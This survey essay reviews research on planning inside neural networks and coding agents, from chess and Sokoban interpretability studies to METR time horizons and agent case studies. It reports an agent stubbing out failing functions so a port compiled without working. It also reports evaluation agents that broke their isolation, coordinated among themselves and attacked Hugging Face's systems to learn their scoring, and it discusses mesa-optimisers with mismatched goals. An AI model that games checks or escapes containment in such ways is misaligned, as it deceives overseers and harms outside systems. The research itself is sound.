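*Probing* tests whether a network contains a particular piece of information. Researchers run the network on thousands of positions, record the activations, and label each position with a fact, such as where the player will move next turn. They then train a small model, the probe, to predict that fact from the activations alone, and test it on new positions. A powerful probe might compute the fact itself, so researchers keep it simple and check that it does much worse when given the raw board or the activations of an untrained network.

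A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to read off. It doesn't show that the network uses it.

*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy in which a different move is best. They then rerun it on the original, replacing the activations at one place in the network with those from the altered copy. If the network stops preferring the right move, that place held information the network needed. Two related methods are *ablation*, in which researchers set some activations or connections to zero, and *steering*, in which they add a pattern found with a probe so that the network represents something different.

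Patching shows that information affects the network's output but not what that information means, so the best studies combine it with probing. Patching can also miss information that the network stores in several places, because replacing one copy leaves the others intact.

### Chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without a search program. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a very strong chess program that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion or so estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish some 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. During play, a short program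 runs the network to score each legal move and picks the move with the highest score. "Amortized" in the title means that the search is done in advance, during training.

The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. The network also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6 per cent for AlphaZero using tree search. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so the network could not have memorised most of the answers.

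These results are strong evidence that the network has stored knowledge that extends to new positions, but they don't show whether it looks ahead internally. The system as a whole compares alternatives by scoring each legal move on its predicted result. However, a few lines of hand-written code make that comparison, and each score could come from pattern recognition.

The network's main weakness appears when several moves are certain to win. It gives them all the top score and keeps no record of its previous moves, so it may begin one winning sequence and switch to another on the next turn. In one game, a smaller version of the network chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three, and delays like this can eventually turn a win into a draw. For rated games, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever all of them looked more than 99 per cent certain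 to win. On Bratman's theory, the problem would be a lack of commitment, because nothing the network decides on one turn constrains what it does on the next.

An external search program still helps a great deal. Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In their tournament, the network that proposes Leela's moves was rated 2292 by itself, and the full program, with a modest tree search, was rated 2858. By the usual formula, the full program would take about 96 per cent of the points in a match against the network alone.

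### Look-ahead in Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a version of Leela's move-proposing network with the search program switched off. Each of its 15 layers keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine each square's activations separately. The network has no built-in planner, but its developers trained it to imitate the results of an earlier version's tree search. They also gave it, for each square, a list of the other squares that a piece could reach from there in one move.

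The researchers wanted positions that rules of thumb would not solve. From 900,000 puzzles, they removed those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself failed, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate on the third move by moving a rook to h4.

For the patching, the researchers chose small changes to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then replaced the activations at one square in one layer. Doing this in layer 10, at the square where the third move would land, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. This divides the odds by about 6.6, so a probability of 50 per cent would fall to 13 per cent. Apart from the first move's own square and the square the researchers had altered, the most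 important of the remaining squares had a much smaller average effect, which would reduce 50 per cent only to about 37 per cent.

They also found a likely route by which this information reaches the first move. Transformers contain *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position to another, which in Leela means from square to square. One of its 360 heads often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking that single connection was enough to lower a move's probability from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

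Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. In the rook puzzle, the "rook heads" can carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook there would attack. Blocking this information typically had a large effect, but only in the heads for the right piece. The network's choice therefore depends on both where the rook would go and what it would do after it arrived.

A simple probe identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

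Together, these experiments are good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of moves. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary games, because the researchers selected positions where look-ahead was likely. The evidence is weakest for the second move, the opponent's reply. Patching its square had no comparable effect, perhaps because the reply in these puzzles is usually obvious. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares different lines.

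### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied that question in the same network. He extended the method to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth. Probes found the seventh move more often than in an untrained network, but their accuracy was low, and he thinks the seventh move is close to the network's limit. Probes also found information about the opponent's replies, but patching did not show that the network relied on it directly.

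The effect depended on where the pieces landed. It was strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else, as in the knight sacrifice, and weak when the player's next move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. The attention head identified by Jenner and colleagues mattered most when checkmate was near, while a different head was more active in longer puzzles without a checkmate. The same landing patterns had similar effects at moves one to three, three to five and five to seven. This suggests that the network can reuse a mechanism at different distances, but only for certain kinds of sequence. Cruz accepts that he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

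To test whether Leela represents alternative lines of play, he found 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which it gave roughly equal probabilities. He then patched the square where the *third* move of one line would land, and this often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other line. The network must therefore hold information about both continuations at once, with each supporting its own first move.

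This is the best evidence in the chess studies that a network compares alternatives, but it is weaker than it looks because the probabilities of all the legal moves have to add up to one. Anything that makes B less likely therefore makes other moves more likely, and A was the main rival. The result would be the same if the network followed the two lines separately and combined them only when calculating the final probabilities. Whether that counts as comparing alternatives is partly a matter of definition. The experiment does not show a step in which the network estimates how well each line turns out and selects the better one.

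### Sokoban: learning from reward alone

Both chess networks learned from programs that search, so their look-ahead might imitate that search. Sokoban provides a cleaner test. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck and the level is lost.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without a world model, a planning procedure or examples from an expert. Their network, DRC, is a stack of layers with memory. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, and each pass is called a "tick". The memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of activations for every square.

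They deliberately judged planning by behaviour, asking whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that copied a planner almost perfectly. They looked for three marks of a planner: success on new levels, learning from limited data, and better results with more time to compute before acting. They report that DRC had all three. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 per cent of new levels at the standard difficulty. Networks with a built-in planning structure did worse. One designed to simulate possible futures solved 84 per cent, and one modelled on a classic planning calculation solved 56 per cent.

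The effect of hand-coded planning depended on how well it suited the problem. It hindered the network in that comparison, but on a simpler task, finding a way through a large grid of obstacles, the network modelled on the planning calculation learned faster than DRC. After a million steps it solved 80 per cent of the grids, while DRC solved 30 per cent. After ten million steps DRC was slightly ahead, at 99 per cent to 97.

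DRC's architecture also matters, even though it contains no built-in planner. A similar network whose memory did not follow the layout of the board solved only 74 per cent of Sokoban levels. DRC's designers gave it a suitable place to lay out a plan and enough repeated steps to work on one, and it learned to plan through training.

### What the network does with extra time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of DRC and tested the effect of extra computation. They added "thinking steps", in which the network processes the same view of the board again and the program ignores the move it outputs. Six of these at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent. In levels that the network could solve only with this extra time, its usual mistake without it was to push the first box onto a target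 about four steps too early, which could block the others.

Early in a level, the network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step carries a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving it six thinking steps removed about three-quarters of these early circles. When they trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty, standing still replaced much of the walking. The plan that a probe could read from the activations also improved faster during circles than at other times. These results suggest that training rewarded the network for delaying an irreversible push until its plan was ready.

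Their probes also show why finding information in a network isn't enough. They trained probes to predict several facts about the future, then steered the network towards a different answer to see whether its next action changed to match. The F1 score in the table measures accuracy up to a maximum of 100, and falls if the probe raises false alarms or misses true cases.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Steering changed the action as intended |
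|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the player will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target the player will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but steering with it had almost no effect. The network seems to act mainly on its plan for the boxes, and the rest may be a by-product. Steering the boxes often failed when the new push would have trapped one. The success rate rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers counted every case in which any of the three other directions worked without trapping the box. The network might be checking where a push leads, but a learned habit of not pushing boxes against walls would have the same effect.

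### Changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a network plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained two probes that label each square up, down, left, right or never. One predicts how the player will next enter the square, and the other predicts which way the next box will leave it. When they drew the labels for a whole board as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

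The main experiment used 200 versions of levels designed so that the player can take a short or a long route to the boxes. The network normally takes the short one. The researchers steered the squares on the short route towards "never", and the first square of the long route towards the direction the player would have to take. They left the rest of the long route alone, so the network had to work it out. It then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer steered. Steering in random directions with similar strength worked in about 30 per cent of cases. A similar experiment that diverted a box succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, still well above random steering.

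This is convincing evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. If it were only a table of good moves, adding "never step here" would not make it find another route. The evidence that the network *evaluates* plans is weaker, because it comes from individual examples. In one, the arrows first show an obvious but blocked route for a box, and then a longer one that works. In another, the network switches two boxes to different targets. These look like plans being tested and rejected, but Bush and colleagues did not change the predicted outcome of a plan to see whether the network would drop it.

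In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked separately for a plan and for a search among several plans. They found a plan in the network but did not find a search. They found no activations that recorded the value of each plan, though they had low confidence in this negative result.

### How the plan grows

A later study of the same network explains why a separate value might be hard to find. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's weights, the fixed numbers that training adjusts, as well as its activations. DRC's memory consists of 96 *channels*, each with one activation for every square. They identified 59 of these as "path channels". A high activation in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will later move right. The patterns of weights that connect neighbouring squares and channels are called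 *kernels*, and they build the plan in stages:

1. *Start.* Some kernels respond to the objects on the board and activate a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. *Extend.* Others lengthen these pieces of path by a square or so at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The kernels for going straight on are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
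3. *Stop.* Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative values, which keep a path from growing through or past them.
4. *Prune.* If a path runs into an obstacle, the same kernels pass the negative value back along it. The last few steps disappear, and another path can take their place.
5. *Choose.* Where two paths would send a box from the same square in different directions, each direction suppresses the other. The stronger one wins.

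Suppose a box can reach a target by a route of six squares or one of ten, and each path grows by one square from both ends at every tick. The short route joins up after three ticks and the long one after five. By the time the long route joins up, the short one is usually strong enough to suppress it. The network therefore prefers short routes without measuring their length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes.

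Several experiments support the account. Repeatedly erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels through which the two directions suppress each other left both routes active. After the researchers made the path-extending kernels 1.4 times as strong, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards could solve a 40-by-40 one. Their detailed analysis covers only one network and is incomplete, because they could not interpret 21 of the channels, but they found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks.

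The network does more than look ahead along one line. It compares alternatives by developing several possible paths, discarding those that fail and selecting among the rest. The remaining paths compete, and the one that connects first usually wins. A conventional search program would instead predict the result of each plan, score it and choose the plan with the highest score. The network performs counterfactual search if that requires only that rejected options affect the choice through where they would lead. The evidence doesn't show that it gives each outcome an explicit score, which a stricter definition would require.

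The finding may not apply to networks in general. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban and in a DRC network that plays a version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban also has a small board, fixed rules and plans that can be drawn as arrows.

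### Language models

Language models are much larger, and their plans can't be mapped onto a board. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They found that before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, candidate words for the rhyme were already active inside it. When they suppressed the candidate it was going to use, the model wrote a line that ended with a different word.

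This is look-ahead, since the word that will end the line influences the words before it. The model may have more than one candidate rhyme at the same time, which is a step towards comparison. But this does not show that it works out the line each rhyme would lead to and chooses between the results. A line of verse is also only a few words long, whereas a coding agent may have to keep to an aim for hours.

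Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that the Sokoban account describes the network's weights, which are the same for every level, whereas each explanation from Lindsey's team covers only what the model did with one prompt. A collection of such explanations can show that a language model sometimes plans ahead, but not that it has a general procedure for doing so.

### Which of these networks is an optimiser?

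*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that runs an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective, a definition Ngo found promising. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets it. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but only its designer searched for a way to do so.

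Training a network is a search through possible settings of its weights. If training produces a network that also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimiser*. They worry that its objective may differ from the one its trainers used. Suppose developers reward a network for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The network might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it was tested in a maze with a blue door.

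The chess system that Ruoss and colleagues built selects the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, but people wrote the loop that makes this selection. Their experiments don't show that the network inside is an optimiser. Leela's network looks ahead and can represent two lines of play at once, but nobody has found an objective inside it that it uses to score them.

DRC is the strongest candidate. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that it settles whether mesa-optimisers that act as agents exist. They point to its internal planning process and to the path activations, which work somewhat like estimates of value. They also found a harmless mismatch with training, in that the reward penalised every step but the path activations do not record a plan's length. The case for internal search is good, but the case for an explicitly represented objective is less clear. The network represents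 the targets and grows paths from them, but nobody has identified a part of it that represents the goal of getting boxes onto them. Ngo's doubt about what a human brain explicitly represents applies here too.

Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether language models that act as agents optimise a goal internally. The definition may also not capture everything that makes such systems worrying. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system which searches will pursue a coherent objective, but they add that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. DRC plans, delays and changes course in ways that nobody programmed, but its plans cover only the boxes on one small board. It would therefore score high on planning in Ngo's list of traits and close to zero on scale.

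## Behaviour: planning tests and records of agents at work

Researchers can trace a plan through a network that plays Sokoban, but the networks inside today's coding agents are far larger, so most of what people know about those agents comes from watching what they do. In controlled tests, researchers know the right answer in advance and can check each step against it. Accounts of agents on real projects cover more realistic work, but they make it harder to tell what caused a success or a failure.

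### Two abilities that both count as planning

A planner has to know what each action does and which states are reachable through some sequence of actions. Suppose a parcel has to travel to another city by truck and plane. To check whether a truck can load it now, the planner needs only the locations of the truck and the parcel, but whether the parcel can reach the other city depends on all the routes the vehicles could take.

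Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked whether language models have one planning ability or several. They tested 11 models from three families on 1,040 questions covering eight kinds of planning task. The models answered directly or after reasoning step by step, and most also worked in a scaffold with files for listing visited states and dead ends.

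The researchers then compared statistical explanations of the scores. In the simplest, a language model has one ability *θ*, a question has one difficulty *b*, and the chance of a correct answer rises with *θ* − *b*. The explanation that best balanced accuracy and simplicity had two abilities and multiplied their effects:

P(correct) = σ(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × σ(*θ*₂ − *b*₂)

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. If one ability exceeds the difficulty by 2 and the other falls short by 2, the chance of success is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.1. If strength in one could make up for weakness in the other, the two would cancel out and the chance would be 0.5.

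Huang and colleagues distinguish *operational reasoning*, judging what actions are possible now and what they change, from *structural enumeration*, working out what is reachable and what every successful plan must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but did little for structural enumeration. On questions about which actions could ever become possible, models that reasoned step by step were right 63 per cent of the time when the questions were yes-or-no, and 3 per cent when they had to produce the answer themselves.

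A further experiment suggests that the difficulty lies more in setting up a search than in using its results. On questions about reachable states, one model with 27 billion parameters scored 57 per cent after step-by-step reasoning. It scored 70 per cent when the researchers supplied a complete list of reachable states, but only 35 per cent when they asked it to write a program to generate the list, mostly because its programs described the problem wrongly. This matters for counterfactual search because a system can't compare options properly without accurate information about where they lead.

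The researchers tested only openly available models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the strongest current systems may differ. They also settled on two abilities partly for simplicity, since an explanation with four predicted new answers slightly better. Even so, the results make "can it plan?" too coarse a question for deciding whether something is an agent, because a model may predict the effect of each action well and still be poor at finding out which goals are possible.

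### The same model as a tool and as an agent

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) compared language models in two roles that correspond closely to a tool and an agent. As a tool, the model read a task description and returned a complete plan. As an agent, it worked in a scaffold and chose one step at a time, either inspecting the current state or changing it.

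The 50 tasks included stacking blocks, delivering parcels and assigning hospital beds. The models read them in ordinary English, while a program checked every action against a hidden formal description. In the hospital tasks, discharging a patient left a dirty bed that nobody else could use yet. An agent's attempt ended if it tried an action whose conditions didn't hold, and a tool's plan was invalid if it included one.

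In principle, the agent should do at least as well as the tool. It can obtain the full description with four queries, work out a complete plan just as the tool would, and then carry it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove this, provided the agent is allowed enough steps. The agent's step allowance was large enough for every successful plan they observed.

All four models did worse as agents than as tools. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved up to 31 of the 40 solvable tasks as a tool but at most 16 as an agent. The agents inspected the state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, and they never inspected it in 58 per cent of the attempts in which they acted. About two-thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an impossible action.

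The proof shows that the environment did not cause the shortfall, but it doesn't show whether the model or the scaffold did. The scaffolds prompted the model for one action at a time, and the researchers suspect that the agents committed to actions before they had a complete plan. So a model that can write a valid plan when asked for one may not do so when it has to act.

The systems were also bad at recognising impossible goals, doing so in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks. They wrongly declared a task unsolvable once in 1,440 attempts. In one unsolvable task, a robot had to move balls that neither of its grippers could pick up, and most systems produced a plan or started work anyway. A planning agent in Bratman's sense needs to know when to drop an intention as well as how to carry it out.

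These results may not hold for current agents. The researchers chose older models without training in long reasoning, because developers had proposed the scaffolds for such models. They also ran each combination only once. Their rule of ending an attempt after one impossible action is harsher than most software, which reports an error and lets the agent try again.

### Having an ability and using it

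A system may fail at a task because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured the difference. They define *goal-directedness* as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal, and calculate it as:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

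In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. The model can measure each block, but the measurements are noisy, so it has to repeat them to get a good estimate. Suppose the model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but its towers average 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring skill allows.

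To estimate that skill, the researchers gave each model the measuring job alone and recorded its errors. They then simulated building the tower with errors of the same size. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height and building them despite random disturbances.

Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built its towers without taking any more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but a large gap remained between its abilities and its performance.

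Goal-directedness also differed from success. No model was perfect at planning and building the two towers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to doing as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when the researchers told it which towers to build, but no better than the other models at the whole task, so it scored lower for goal-directedness. This supports Ngo's point that an intelligent agent may be able to plan without always doing so.

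The measure depends on separating the parts of a task from the skill of combining them, and that skill is itself a kind of planning. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, but some needed a hint that their first arrangement of blocks might not be the best one. Without the hint, a model may fail to compare alternatives even when it could evaluate each one. The study tested only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, so a low score may mean that another aim is competing with that goal. For example, training that rewards short answers could make a model stop measuring early.

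A wrong move can also come from a mistaken picture of the world. Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), using GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares and received the whole grid as text. It chose an optimal move less often as the grids got larger and had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. This suggests that it was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout.

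A useless key distracted the model more. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always collected the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it may associate keys with progress in games. An observer seeing only these moves might conclude that the model had a second goal.

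They also trained probes to read a map of the grid from the model's activations. The maps were blurred but usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been correct. This suggests that many errors came from a poor map rather than from abandoning the goal. But overall, the model's moves matched the best route on the real grid more often than the best route on the decoded map, so the probe may have added errors to the map.

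Other probes tested for the plan itself. After the model had reasoned, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. No probe predicted five moves in a row correctly more than about 7 per cent of the time, which is far above chance but weak evidence of a detailed plan. Changing the activations in a single layer had no effect on the model's choices. The evidence that the model uses the information the probes detected is therefore much weaker than for the Sokoban networks.

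Short tests may help predict how well agents perform on long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented by Brown, Du Toit and colleagues at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, compares simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability with scores on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems for agents to fix. An adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in SWE-bench scores.

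The correlation fits the idea that adapting to changes is central to long tasks, but does not establish it. Stronger models tend to do better at most things, so a test of another ability might predict coding scores equally well. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary and say they need to test more models. Their predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large margins of error.

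### How long a task can agents complete?

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent *time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs.

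METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then has the model attempt every task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Suppose a model completes 90 per cent of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 50 per cent of those that take two hours, and 10 per cent of those that take 16 hours. Its 50 per cent horizon is two hours, but its 80 per cent horizon on the same curve is only about 32 minutes. A long 50 per cent horizon therefore doesn't mean the model is dependable on tasks of that length.

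| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from an analysis METR (2026) published in January, which found that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method and lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The increase is still very large, since 16 hours is more than 250 times 3.5 minutes.

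On its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January collection take a person eight hours or longer. Once a model completes most of these, its time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time, is near or beyond the length of the longest tasks. The estimate then depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

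The human times are also uncertain. In its March analysis, METR (2026) gave one estimate that correcting them would reduce the longest horizons by about 30 per cent. That would shorten a 16-hour horizon to about 11 hours. METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

A time horizon also applies only to the kind of task tested, mostly software and research. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a two-hour horizon for software might therefore manage only one to three minutes of such work. Most of the results also come from METR's own scaffold (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*), so they describe the model and that scaffold together.

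METR's 2025 paper attributes the rise mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This fits Soares's claim that finishing long tasks takes persistence in pursuing a target. The finding doesn't show whether that target could differ from the one people chose, because METR sets every goal and counts only progress towards it as success.

### Agents with an open research question

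On real projects, people and agents may share the planning, so it helps to ask who set the goal, who made the plan and who revised it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left almost all of the planning to the agents. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, and had an author of each submission grade the results.

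One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data in a table differ from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the language model, and additional computing power for experiments. It could also create subagents, which are separate copies of the model with their own tasks.

People set the goal and the rules, while the agents chose the hypotheses and experiments. The original authors thought the early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. The agents also did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, except for one scaffold bug that the researchers had to fix. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

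The agents revised their plans often, but only in small ways. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. It got some positive results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent, which was working on a detector, rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before its original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that such a detector was impossible, and its reviewer called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

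Both agents had access to AI reviewers, and their own review subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again. Cariani distinguishes revising a plan from reconsidering it. The agents kept revising how they would finish the paper but did not seriously reconsider whether the project was worth finishing. They also left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, much as the block-measuring models stopped before using their abilities fully.

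Kirgis and colleagues don't think the scaffold explains this, because an agent could have given the question to a new subagent without the history of failed attempts. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for coding agents. That agent used better data but spent its whole budget in just over two days, and its paper had many of the same weaknesses. Some of the agents' behaviour may still have come from the set-up, which required a paper and gave them no option to report failure.

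The evidence covers only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The core team also discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The failures are still specific enough to be informative. The agents carried out long sequences of work and recovered from technical faults, but they were poor at noticing when their whole approach needed to change.

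### Porting Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a different division of work in a large software project. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. It contained more than 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig and had recurring memory errors. Sumner describes using about 50 automated workflows over 11 days to translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such errors.

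Sumner set the goal and chose the strategy, which was to translate everything at once, keep the program's existing structure, and leave improvements until later. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's model, how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Inside each workflow, the agents did most of the detailed planning and repair. One copy of Claude typically wrote or fixed a piece of code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. At one stage, 64 copies worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. They had plenty of precise feedback, because the original program showed how the new one should behave and Bun's tests included a million checks.

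The larger revisions usually began with Sumner. Two minutes into the full translation, several copies of Claude began interfering with one another's work by using commands that set aside or discarded changes. He asked Claude to prohibit those commands in the workflow. Later, when he asked for all the parts of the program to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, so the program compiled but didn't work. Sumner added a rule that reviewers must reject workarounds that needed long explanations, and the problem stopped within hours.

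So the project fell between ordinary use of a tool and the work of an independent agent. The agents chose far more actions than one engineer could have checked, but Sumner set the strategy, watched for recurring mistakes and had the process changed when it went wrong. His account doesn't show what would have happened without him.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work. Willison (2026), a software developer, provides some independent evidence that the result is in use. He examined his installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including parts of Bun.

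The port succeeded and the research projects failed, but this doesn't show that supervision was the reason. The Bun agents used a different model and had a working program to copy, while the research agents had to decide what would count as a good answer. A fairer comparison would give the same agents both kinds of task, with and without someone to correct the overall approach.

### The July 2026 incident

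Agents can also coordinate a strategy that their operators did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

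People had set the evaluation, but the agents worked out and coordinated the attack among themselves. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI realised only about a week later that its agents were probably responsible, so no supervisor was correcting their strategy as Sumner did with Bun.

This is strong evidence that agents can organise a long strategic effort without a person directing each stage. It is less clear what it implies about their goals. The agents may have treated knowledge of the scoring as a way to complete the task they had been given, or training may have given them a more general tendency to seek high scores. The attack is consistent with both explanations, although they predict different behaviour where nobody keeps score.

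### Which part revised the plan?

Records of behaviour can show that a plan changed, and often when, but they give much less evidence about which part of the system changed it. When the research agent gave up its search for a detector and began arguing that none existed, the change may have come from the language model's reasoning. The scaffold may also have contributed by requiring a finished paper, or by restarting the session after errors. The 14 restarts in that run removed some of the accumulated text.

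An agent's written reasoning may give a reason for the change, but that reason need not describe the process that produced the next action. The Bun account is clearer only because Sumner recorded when he intervened, and even there it is hard to separate the model's contribution from that of the reviewing steps. Controlled comparisons of scaffolds are a better way to separate the two.

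## Controlled comparisons: do hand-written planning scaffolds limit a system?

If two scaffolds call the same language model on the same tasks and one solves more of them, the difference comes from the program around the model or from chance. But such comparisons measure whole scaffolds, and an engineer who adds a planning step often also changes the memory, the tools and the number of model calls.

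### From a fixed pipeline to a bare loop

Scaffolds differ in how much engineers decide before the system has seen its task. A program for repairing software bugs could take any of these forms:

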